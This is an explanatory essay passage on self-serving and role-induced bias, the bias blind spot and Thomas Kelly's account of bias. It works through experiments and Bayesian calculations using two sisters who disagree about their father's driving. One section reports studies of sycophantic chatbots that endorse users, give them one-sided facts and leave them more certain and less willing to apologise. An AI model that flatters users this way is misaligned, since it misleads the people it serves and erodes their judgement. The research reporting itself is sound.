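Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues looked for the same effect in bargaining. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) begins with the puzzle of why the two sides in a lawsuit often fail to settle, even though trials are expensive and risky. The paper cites a study of asbestos cases in which only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent reached the plaintiffs.

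In their experiments, pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew that their files were identical. They had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the driver would have to pay what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material. The judge had awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and wrote down what settlement seemed fair.

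Loewenstein and colleagues published the first version in 1993. On average, the motorcyclists guessed $14,527 more than the drivers, and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher, according to a review of experiments in law and economics on the legal site FindLaw. The students knew that the other side would not see these figures, so they could not have inflated them as a bargaining tactic. In the 1995 version, Autor explains, students also earned a dollar for guessing within $5,000 of the award, while a $40,000 settlement was worth only four dollars.

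Pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle. In a later experiment with the same case, Babcock and colleagues studied 49 pairs of business students, about half of whom had first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The motorcyclist's guess at the award exceeded the driver's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the ten that did not.

Even a gap of $41,800 between the two sides' guesses should not have prevented a deal. Each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement, up to $25,000, so failing to settle cost a pair $50,000. If the motorcyclist expected an award of $60,000 and the driver expected $20,000, then after fees the motorcyclist would expect to keep $35,000 from a trial and the driver would expect to lose $45,000. At the start, both should have preferred any settlement between those two figures.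 Some pairs probably held out, each side hoping the other would give way, but people may also turn down a profitable settlement because they think it unfair. In the 1993 experiment, the gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement predicted failure to settle slightly better than the gap between their guesses did. Changing the size of the legal costs made no significant difference.

These results left open whether the bias caused the failures. Stubborn people, for example, might both expect more from a judge and concede less to an opponent. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when students learned their roles. Some pairs learned them before reading the file. Others read the file, wrote down their guesses and their fair settlements, and only then learned which side they were on. According to the review on FindLaw, 94 per cent of pairs settled when they read the file first,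 compared with 72 per cent when they knew their roles first. The two sides' guesses and ideas of fairness differed only when they had known their roles while reading. Stubbornness cannot explain the difference, since both groups would have contained the same mixture of stubborn and easy-going people.

This experiment has been very influential, but the effect it found may be much smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller than in the original. In a Bayesian analysis, the new data fitted no effect better than an effect of the original size. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful, which seems generous. Their result supports the direction of the original finding,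 but the drop from 94 to 72 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

Several of these studies suggest that people become biased while weighing the evidence. After bargaining, students in the 1995 experiment rated the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side. Hippel and Hoeppner found that one-sided weighing of the arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role, although that effect was small in their data. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and pairs with more biased ideas of fairness had longer strikes. Autor suggests that the order matters so much because it is easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made.

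People outside the laboratory can also choose which facts to compare. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which again found self-serving ideas of fairness. Each side was asked which other school districts made a fair comparison, and negotiations were more likely to fail when their answers differed. A union that believes in paying teachers what similar districts pay can still arrive at a higher figure than the board by counting different districts as similar. However, as Autor points out, negotiators may choose their comparisons for tactical reasons, and nobody assigned them to their sides at random.

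### Showing bias without knowing who is right

Researchers can tell that the participants' judgment went wrong in these experiments without knowing what the motorcyclist deserved. Both sides used the same file to predict what he would be awarded, and their predictions differed in a consistent direction. Researchers can use this method whenever two people make claims that can't both be true.

Shares of joint work are the simplest case. The economics paper *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites a 1979 study by Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly, which found that husbands and wives overestimated their own share of household tasks such as making breakfast, shopping for groceries and caring for children. Researchers can detect this without observing the couple, because the two true shares must add up to 100 per cent.

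Suppose Anna says that she does 70 per cent of the work of looking after their father, and Ruth says that she does 45 per cent. If Anna's true share is *t*, then Ruth's is 100 − *t*, and their errors add up to:

(70 − *t*) + (45 − (100 − *t*)) = 15

Whatever their true shares are, the sisters have claimed 15 points too much between them. But the sum isn't enough to tell how much each of them overclaimed. Anna may have overclaimed by all 15 points, or Ruth may have, or Ruth may have claimed 25 too many and Anna ten too few.

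A total above 100 percent also doesn't show why the sisters overclaimed. Each sister was present for everything she did herself but for only some of what the other did, so she could overestimate her own share without any wish to look good. One pair's total may also be too high by chance. Honest guesses with random errors would add up to less than 100 percent about as often as more, so showing a bias requires many pairs whose totals are too high on average.

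Two opponents' chances of winning must also add up to 100 per cent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between language models available in early 2025 and privately asked each model, after each of three rounds, how likely it was to win. The average answer should have been 50 per cent, but it began at 72.9 per cent and rose to 83.3 per cent. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances at 65 per cent on average.

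In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 students in his classes at two American law schools to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play a judge in a mock Supreme Court hearing. The insider-trading case was real, but the Court had declined to hear it and so never ruled on it. After the mock hearing, the students predicted who would win. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 per cent of the judges. In most semesters, students had received their roles less than an hour before.

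These students had no money at stake, and they made their predictions after the argument was over. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced" to "self-serving" for the effect. He credits this point to Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner, who found in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014) that the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a motive to favour one side. A student who argued for the government has spent her time finding reasons why it should win, and she still has those reasons when she makes her prediction. A stake in the outcome may often work in the same indirect way, by determining which side of the case a person thinks about.

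Spamann cautions that the thirty-point gap does not show which side was biased or how many students were. Only one side's advocates may have been biased, or both sides may have underestimated the government's chances, with those who argued for it doing so by less. The gap is also compatible with 70 per cent of students having no bias at all. It would arise if, whichever side they argued, 20 per cent would have predicted a government win and 50 per cent a defeat, while the other 30 per cent predicted whatever suited their role.

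The test is harder to apply to Anna and Ruth's disagreement about the driving. The law students within each group had the same materials and argued a side chosen at random, whereas the sisters have seen different things, Anna from the house next door and Ruth on the trauma ward. Their estimates of the risk, 2 and 10 per cent, can't both be right, but some of the eight-point difference may reflect what each knows that the other doesn't. To find out how much is bias, someone would have to swap the sisters' circumstances and ask them both again.

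## Why introspection, warnings and agreeable company leave the belief in place

Anna and Ruth can't swap circumstances, so they have to check themselves for bias in some other way. Most people do this by introspection. Suppose a friend suggests that Ruth's job has distorted her view of her father's driving. Ruth thinks back over how she formed that view and remembers the accident figures, the gatepost and her father's age. She doesn't remember any wish to exaggerate the danger, so she sincerely tells her friend that her job has nothing to do with it.

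### Looking inward for bias

Ruth was unlikely to find a bias by looking for one, because a bias is a difference between what she thinks and what she would have thought in another job, and she can examine only what she thinks. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) describes a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which students watched one of two interviews with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant, but the students didn't notice that his manner had affected them. They even claimed that the accent had made them like or dislike him.

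Emily Pronin, a psychologist at Princeton University, calls people's trust in this kind of search the *introspection illusion*. People judge themselves largely by their thoughts, feelings and intentions, giving little weight to what they did, but they judge others mainly by behaviour. This is partly because they can't observe other people's thoughts, but Pronin argues that people also value their own introspections more than another person's even when they have access to both.

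Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, tested this with the social intelligence test that Pronin had earlier given to pairs of strangers. This time every test-taker received a low score. They talked into a recorder about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then rated how much their score had biased that rating. Observers saw each person's score and validity rating, and half of them also heard the recording.

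Test-takers rated themselves as less biased than observers rated them, and hearing the recordings did not bring observers closer to the test-takers' view. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had shown any awareness that they might be biased. In a later check, a large majority of listeners thought the recordings were genuine. So people could accept that someone had reported her thoughts honestly and still think her biased.

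The observers judged bias by behaviour. The harsher a test-taker was about the test, the more bias observers saw in them (a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Test-takers' ratings of their own bias were much less closely related to how harsh they had been (0.17). In a second experiment, in which people compared their own traits with the average, the correlations were 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. These figures are imprecise because the samples were small. For 27 test-takers, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the test-takers may have taken more account of their behaviour than the measured figure suggests.

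The observers had good reason to suspect bias in general, since most pairs in the earlier experiment had shown it. But they couldn't tell whether any particular test-taker was biased, because she might have had the same low opinion of the test if she had passed.

People may even mean different things by "bias" when they judge themselves and when they judge others. Pronin and Kugler described a roulette wheel that had landed on red four times in a row and asked what it might mean for a gambler to be biased. When the gambler was "you", 68 per cent chose an answer about thinking (that black must be due) over one about behaviour (placing a large bet on black), compared with 42 per cent when the gambler was called Linda. If Anna denies being biased, she may mean that she has never thought "I don't want to be the chauffeur", while Ruth, by calling her biased, may mean that Anna keeps siding with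 the answer that saves her the driving.

### Using a method one knows to be biased

*People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments on whether people doubt their judgement when they know they reached it by a biased method. In the first, people took a test and learned that they had failed. Some then assessed the test's quality by concentrating on its weaknesses, while others used an objective method or chose their own. In the other two, people rated paintings using a method that was openly biased or openly objective.

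People who used the biased methods recognised that the methods were biased, but still claimed to have been relatively objective. Their judgements were biased too. In the third experiment, people also predicted beforehand how much the method would bias them. They saw themselves as more objective after using the method than before.

Pronin's chapter describes a similar result from 2005. Some students estimated their chances of good and bad events, such as finding a good job or developing lung cancer, while others only imagined making such estimates. Those who had made the estimates were less willing to admit that they might be biased. This is plausibly because people who make a judgement remember trying to be fair and treat that memory as evidence that they succeeded.

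### Telling people about the bias

Pronin and colleagues tested a direct warning on 91 Stanford students. The students first compared themselves with other students there on three good traits (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Overall, 79 of the 91 rated themselves better than average. On the next page they read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this. The researchers then asked them how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them.

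Of the 79 students, 24 per cent said that such measures would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. Pronin and colleagues doubt that embarrassment explains why so few admitted overrating themselves. They had told the students that most people show the effect and that the researchers wanted to know about it, which should have made it easier to admit.

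Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 653 Americans and Canadians who had just compared their own biases with other people's whether objective measures would agree with their ratings. About 58 per cent said yes, 19 per cent expected to do worse than they had rated themselves, and 23 per cent expected to do better.

Someone who is warned can reasonably answer that her ratings were accurate. If she had expected an objective measure to rate her lower, she should have given herself a lower rating. The warning doesn't prove that she made a mistake, since most people can rationally rate themselves above average. But this can't justify all of the Stanford students' answers. At most 45 of the 91 can be in the better half of their group. So if "average" means the median and these students were typical of Stanford, at least 34 of the 79 were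 in the worse half, yet only 19 thought that they had overrated themselves.

Warning people about the limits of introspection worked better. Pronin and Kugler gave students an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about how much of people's behaviour happens without their awareness and how little introspection reveals about it. The students then compared their own susceptibility to bias with their classmates' in what they thought was a separate study. They did not rate themselves as less susceptible, while students who had read an unrelated article did.

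Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, notes that warnings about particular biases have had only limited success. She suggests that people need to understand both what a bias does and that it can act without their noticing. It was not yet known whether people who learned this would correct their judgements. Ruth, for example, could accept that she is as biased as anyone else and still put the chance of an accident at 10 per cent.

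### Whether intelligence helps

The evidence doesn't suggest that better reasoners notice their own biases more easily. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2012 study by West, Meserve and Stanovich, in which people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had *larger* blind spots. These people might have been right to think themselves less biased, so the researchers also tested them for the biases. The size of a person's blind spot was mostly unrelated to how they did on these tests.

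In 2015, Scopelliti and colleagues found no relation between the blind spot and people's verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. They found a small relation with maths scores, but better scorers had smaller blind spots, the opposite of what West and colleagues had found. The two studies are hard to compare because West and colleagues asked about errors in reasoning, such as judging a decision by how it turned out, while Scopelliti and colleagues asked mostly about social biases, such as taking credit for success. Both studies also used self-reported SAT scores.

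Mandel and colleagues therefore gave people a reasoning test and asked about both kinds of bias. In each of their two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, better reasoners had slightly larger blind spots. The correlation was 0.20 both times, so reasoning ability accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in blind spot size. The larger blind spots arose because better reasoners rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and other people as more biased in the second.

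The second experiment also tested people for six biases. Better reasoners were less prone to three of them, but this did not explain their larger blind spots. Mandel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people with large blind spots are just reporting a real advantage.

### Two rival explanations

Mandel and colleagues also tested the introspection illusion by asking people how much they had tried to "get inside" their own head or the average respondent's, and how much they had considered how people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler had found that people relied more on introspection for themselves and more on behaviour for others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Differences in how much people relied on introspection accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in their blind spots.

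This is a weak test of the theory because people had to use introspection to report how they made their ratings, and those reports may be wrong if introspection reveals little about how people judge. The same objection applies to the reports Pronin and Kugler collected, but not to their comparison of how observers and test-takers used the same behaviour.

In Mandel and colleagues' tests, the explanation that did best was that the questionnaires themselves produce much of the effect. In a typical item, people read that psychologists have found some bias in people, and then rate how far the average respondent shows it. Anyone who believes the first statement will probably answer "quite a lot". But the statement isn't about her in particular, so she is freer to choose her own rating. As this explanation predicts, about 74 per cent of people in the first experiment rated the average respondent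 above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50 per cent put themselves there. People's ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others.

However, both patterns would probably appear anyway. If people rate themselves lower for any reason, fewer of them will put themselves above the midpoint. Ratings of the average respondent should also vary less than self-ratings, because everyone was rating the same average respondent, while people differ in how biased they are. The wording of a questionnaire cannot easily explain why Pronin and Kugler's observers and test-takers disagreed about one person's opinion of one test, but it may have enlarged the gap that surveys report.

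### Motive or introspection

People may also deny bias because they want to think well of themselves. Pronin's airport survey could not separate this explanation from the introspection illusion. Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, separated the two explanations by describing the same bias in two ways, one stressing its good outcomes and the other its bad outcomes. People showed a smaller blind spot when they read about the good outcomes. In a second study, the more desirable a person thought a bias was, the smaller their blind spot for it.

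Introspection alone doesn't explain this difference, because a bias should be equally hard to notice in oneself however a researcher describes it. But the result may show only that people admit to a bias more readily when it sounds attractive, not that their private beliefs change.

An experiment in Pronin's chapter did the reverse. It changed what introspection seemed to reveal but kept the bias equally discreditable. Students at a selective American university read about an invented plan to take 20 per cent off the admission scores of applicants from the north-east. The researchers printed everything on purple paper and told some students that other people had found the colour irritating. North-eastern students who were told this, and so could blame their annoyance on the paper, rated themselves as less biased about the plan than other north-eastern students did. The difference was only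 just statistically significant.

In another of Pronin's experiments, voters judged ballot proposals that the researchers had randomly linked to one of the two main American parties. Voters who had consciously thought about their party's position admitted more party bias. People therefore seem to rely on introspection to judge their own bias, and they also admit less bias when it would make them look bad. These experiments don't show which matters more.

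### Advisers who agree

Most people also talk to others about their disagreements, and a friend might notice a bias that they missed when they examined their own thinking. But Anna will probably choose a friend who likes her, and that friend will hear only her side. Experiments with chatbots are useful here because researchers can control how much a chatbot agrees with its user. Computer scientists call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it agrees with or flatters its users too much.

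Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one of them, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Afterwards, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour.

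The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them in the wrong. Whether the replies sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference to people's judgements or intentions, and neither did whether people thought a human had written them. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the chatbots that gave them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

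These results don't show how much of the gap came from flattery. The endorsing chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. Nobody made the ratings without advice or after neutral advice, so there was no baseline. The researchers explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The live experiment may also have used conflicts in which people's views were unusually easy to shift. Cheng and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately chose ambiguous situations for this reason.

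*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. They became more certain mainly because they heard one-sided facts, but they enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them.

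One-sided facts can mislead even someone who has no wish to be right. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her father is a safe driver. A neighbour often sees him drive, and a randomly chosen story about one of these drives would be a good one 90 per cent of the time if he is safe and 60 per cent of the time if he isn't. After three such stories, all good, the odds that he is safe would be:

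(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.9 / 0.6)³ ≈ 5.1, or a probability of about 84 per cent

But if the neighbour tells Anna only the good stories, she would hear three good ones whether her father was safe or not. The stories would then not be evidence either way, so she should stay at 60 per cent. If she doesn't realise that the neighbour is choosing them, she will reason correctly from what she hears and still end up at 84 per cent.

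Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make this argument in general form and test it with a number puzzle. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule and asked them to work it out. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. People stated their guess, saw another sequence from a chatbot, then repeated both steps. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might then see 8, 10 and 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. When the chatbot presented random sequences of even numbers instead, 29.5 per cent found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

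### When advice narrows disagreement

Agreeable advice does not always push people further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more supportive, or went straight to their decision.

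About 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's first leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between such people when they had no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

For the more supportive chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations were supporting ones, and the gap was about the same as with no advice. So the extra flattery did no more than cancel the benefit of the conversation. People also became more confident in their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Some of that confidence was justified, because their answers were more accurate on tasks that had a right answer.

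These results may differ from Cheng's partly because the teams made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared using a chatbot with not using one, while Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people with one that criticised them. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard chatbots, only from those instructed to agree or disagree. The teams also measured different things, as one looked at what people decided and the others asked people how right or how certain they felt.

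The tasks also differed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had only just seen each problem and had no quarrel with anyone about it. The chatbot could give them facts and arguments they had not considered, including some against their first leaning. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral tasks, so making a question moral may not be enough to reverse the effect. But none of the tasks asked people to judge their own part in a conflict, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm in disputes that involve people's identity.

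A chatbot can use the tax rules to correct Anna's arithmetic about a tax bill. If she asks whether she or Ruth is being unreasonable, it has only her account of Ruth to go on. The conflicts that Cheng's participants described are more like Anna's argument with Ruth than like the tax bill.

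## Why disagreement makes the other person look biased

Anna's own opinion about their father can be enough to make her suspect Ruth of bias, even if she doesn't know how Ruth reached her opinion. In *Bias*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) argues that a person's view of a question limits what she can consistently think about who is biased on it. He holds that in many disagreements, a rational person must regard the other side as biased, even if she knows nothing about its psychology.

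### Kelly's argument

Kelly describes bias as "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A bathroom scale that always reads two pounds heavy is biased, while one that reads sometimes two pounds heavy and sometimes two pounds light is only inaccurate. When people give opinions about facts, the standard is the truth.

Suppose the sisters each estimate the risk of an accident for five older drivers they know, and Ruth's figure is higher than Anna's every time. If each sister thinks her own figures are about right, Anna has to think Ruth's are systematically too high and Ruth has to think Anna's are systematically too low, even though neither has guessed at the other's motives.

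One disagreement would not be enough to commit Anna to thinking Ruth biased. If Ruth's figures were higher than Anna's for some drivers and lower for others, Anna could put the differences down to ordinary mistakes. *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (Kelly, 2023) argues that whether people are committed to thinking their opponents biased, as well as mistaken, depends on how they disagree. Political opponents often disagree in the same direction on one issue after another, so each side is easily committed to thinking the other biased.

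A review of the book in Public Discourse (2023) quotes Kelly's comparison with a devout student who believes his own religion but won't say that people with incompatible beliefs are wrong. Kelly calls the student's position rationally unstable. Anna would be in the same position if she kept her five figures and said that Ruth's were just as accurate. She can avoid it by becoming less sure of her figures, so Kelly's requirement applies only while she keeps them.

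Kelly also uses this account to explain why people so often answer an accusation of bias with "you only think that I'm biased because you're biased!" The reply can have a reason behind it, even though it sounds like mere retaliation. If Ruth believes her figures, she will think Anna's accusation is mistaken, and it is the mistake she would expect from someone who always underestimates the danger.

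### How this differs from naive realism

Pronin, Gilovich and Ross trace part of the bias blind spot to disagreement. In their explanation, people feel that they see things as they are, so a judgement that differs from their own looks distorted.

In the section of his book headed "Against 'Naïve Realism', For Inevitability", Kelly argues that people would attribute bias to their opponents even without that feeling. Anna could study construal for years and admit that her five figures might be wrong, but as long as she thought them more likely to be right than Ruth's, she would have to think that Ruth probably overestimates the risk. Teaching people about naive realism might make them more polite about their opponents' bias, but on Kelly's account they would still think their opponents biased until they became less sure of their own views.

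The two accounts are compatible, because psychologists explain what people do and Kelly asks what consistency requires of them. People may also see bias when consistency doesn't require them to, for example after a single disagreement.

Kelly's conclusion is milder than it sounds, because he doesn't think a biased person must be unreasonable. In a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, he argued that people can be biased because of their social environment even if their thinking works perfectly. Ruth might reason faultlessly from the patients she meets and still overestimate the danger. He also argued that rationality sometimes requires bias. Public Discourse illustrates a similar point with a basketball referee whose family will be murdered unless he fixes a game. Fixing it would make him biased, but morality and reason both require it.

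Given her five figures, Anna must therefore think that Ruth's judgement is off in one direction, but she need not accept the third tenet of naive realism, that something is wrong with how Ruth thinks. Some people would not call such an error bias if it came from misleading evidence. Astronomers once had good evidence that the sun went round the earth, and it seems odd to call them biased, though they were systematically wrong about the sky. If misleading evidence doesn't count as bias, Anna can conclude only that Ruth is biased *or* has misleading evidence. This matters in practice because Anna could ask Ruth about her evidence without insulting her.

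The published replies to Kelly mostly concern other parts of his account. Celniker and Ballantyne (2024), in *Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror*, discuss his treatment of naive realism and are largely enthusiastic about his theory. They object to his idea of "emergent" biases, which belong to a whole but not to its parts. For example, Kelly believes that a group can be biased even if none of its members are. He defended the possibility of such biases in *Bias Defended* (2024). Anna's suspicion of Ruth concerns one person, so it doesn't depend on whether emergent biases are possible.

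Daniel Greco's commentary concerns Kelly's claim that not even God could have made people reliable at finding their own biases by introspection. Ruth had this difficulty when she looked for a bias from her job. But the claim is very strong. Anna might notice, for example, that she accepts good news about her father at once and questions bad news for an hour. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly argues that his claims about introspection are consistent with the possibilities Greco raises, and he accepts that their credibility depends in some ways on further empirical research.

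### The inference in numbers

Kelly's argument leaves open how strongly Anna should suspect Ruth, and how much of her own confidence she should keep. Bayes' rule gives an answer if we put numbers on what she believes beforehand. Suppose that:

- Anna is 90 per cent sure that their father is safe on roads he knows.
- She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Ruth is a reliable judge of older drivers, who gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time.
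- She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Ruth is biased, and would say "unsafe" 90 per cent of the time whether he was safe or not.

Ruth then says that he is unsafe. There are four possibilities, and for each one Anna multiplies how likely it was beforehand by how likely it made Ruth's answer:

| Possibility | Chance beforehand | Chance Ruth says "unsafe" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is safe, Ruth is reliable | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
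| He is safe, Ruth is biased | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.243 |
| He is unsafe, Ruth is reliable | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.056 |
| He is unsafe, Ruth is biased | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.452 |

The chance that Ruth is biased is the share of the total that comes from the two rows in which she is:

(0.243 + 0.027) / 0.452 ≈ 0.60

The chance that their father is safe comes from the first two rows:

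(0.126 + 0.243) / 0.452 ≈ 0.82

Anna's suspicion of Ruth has doubled, from 30 to 60 per cent, while her confidence about her father has fallen by only eight points. If she had been certain that Ruth was reliable, it would have fallen much further:

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

Anna's suspicion grows because she is already fairly sure of the answer. By her estimate, Ruth had a 26 per cent chance of saying "unsafe" if she is reliable (0.18 + 0.08) and a 90 per cent chance if she is biased. Ruth's answer is therefore about three and a half times as likely if she is biased.

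Now suppose the sisters also disagree about a neighbour. Anna is 90 per cent sure that he is a safe driver too, and Ruth again says "unsafe". If the two cases are independent, Anna can multiply the odds that Ruth is biased by the same factor a second time:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.26)² ≈ 5.1, or a probability of about 84 per cent

The second disagreement also changes what Anna should think about the first. Ruth's opinion of their father now looks less trustworthy, so Anna's confidence that he is safe goes back up from 82 to 87 per cent, although she has learned only that Ruth disagrees with her about someone else as well. Each further disagreement would bring it closer to 90 per cent, where it started.

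Ruth can make the same calculation about Anna. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that their father is unsafe, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Anna is biased and would say "safe" nine times in ten regardless. Her numbers are the same as those in the table, with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. After one phone call, each sister is 82 per cent sure of her own view and thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to be biased. After two disagreements, each thinks the other is 84 per cent likely to be biased. Both suspicions could be correct.

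The calculation also shows why people tend to see less bias in those who agree with them, which Kelly's account is meant to explain too. Here is what three listeners should think after hearing Ruth say "unsafe", if they all began with a 30 per cent suspicion:

| Listener's confidence beforehand that he is safe | Chance that Ruth is biased, after hearing her |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 60 per cent |
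| 50 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 34 per cent |

All three listeners become more suspicious of Ruth, because a biased Ruth would usually say "unsafe". But the listener who agrees with her hardly changes his mind about her, while the one who disagrees comes to think she is probably biased, even though both heard the same words and made no arithmetic mistakes.

### Where the inference goes wrong

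The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people report by attributing a bias to them. Anna's debunking of Ruth is sound only if Anna's starting numbers are sound. Her 90 per cent must rest on something other than Ruth's opinion, such as the weekly drives, and her 30 per cent must be a fair estimate of how often people in Ruth's position are biased. Pronin notes that people tend to overestimate other people's bias. If Anna had started with a suspicion of 50 per cent instead of 30, she would have ended at 78 per cent.

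Anna also needs to have had a particular bias in mind before Ruth spoke, because it is easy to think of one afterwards. She could say that a trauma nurse who calls an old man unsafe has seen too many crashes, or that one who calls him safe has become hardened to them. If Anna had thought a bias in either direction equally likely, Ruth's answer should have raised her suspicion to only 45 per cent.

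A more tempting mistake is to use the same evidence twice. After the phone call, Anna correctly concludes that Ruth is 60 per cent likely to be biased. That evening she reasons that, since Ruth is probably biased, her opinion can't count for much. If Anna goes back to her original 90 per cent confidence that her father is safe and adjusts it for Ruth's opinion, now treating Ruth as 60 per cent likely to be biased, she ends up 87 per cent sure. The right answer was 82 per cent, because the first calculation had already allowed for the possible bias. If she also revises her suspicion of Ruth again, it rises to 84 per cent, as if they had disagreed twice. Counting the call five times would raise it above 99 per cent.

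The same thing happens, though less obviously, when disagreements aren't independent. Ruth may be relying on one table of accident figures when she concludes that both her father and the neighbour are unsafe. If the table is misleading, even a reliable judge who used it would get both cases wrong, so Anna learns less about Ruth from the second disagreement than from the first.

Anna also risks arguing in a circle, a problem that Jonathan Matheson discusses in his response to Kelly, *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question* (2024). She suspects Ruth of bias because she believes her father is safe, so she can't then treat that bias as a new reason to believe he is safe. With the numbers above, suspecting bias can limit how much confidence Anna loses, but it can't take her above the 90 per cent she began with, so she has made a mistake if she ends the call surer than she was before.

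The failure most relevant to the sisters is that neither applies the suspicion to herself. Suppose that their two judgements are the only evidence about their father, that he is as likely to be safe as not, and that each sister has a 30 per cent chance of being biased towards the answer she gives. Someone who heard both sisters and treated them alike would still put the chance that he is safe at 50 per cent, and would think each sister 49 per cent likely to be biased. If Anna does the same calculation but assumes that she is certainly reliable, she puts the chance that he is safe at 66 per cent and the chance that Ruth is biased at 55 per cent. Ruth, making the same exception for herself, puts the chance that he is safe at 34 per cent. In this example, these exceptions account for all of their remaining disagreement.

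The reviewer in Public Discourse recalls that when he taught ethics at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, a colleague wondered how he could cover abortion fairly, since he opposed it. She supported abortion rights, so he asked whether she would wonder the same about a lecturer who shared her view. "But that's different," she said, and went back to her office. She might have had grounds for treating him differently if she had known something about how he taught. But the reason she gave was that he was committed to a position, and so were lecturers on her side.

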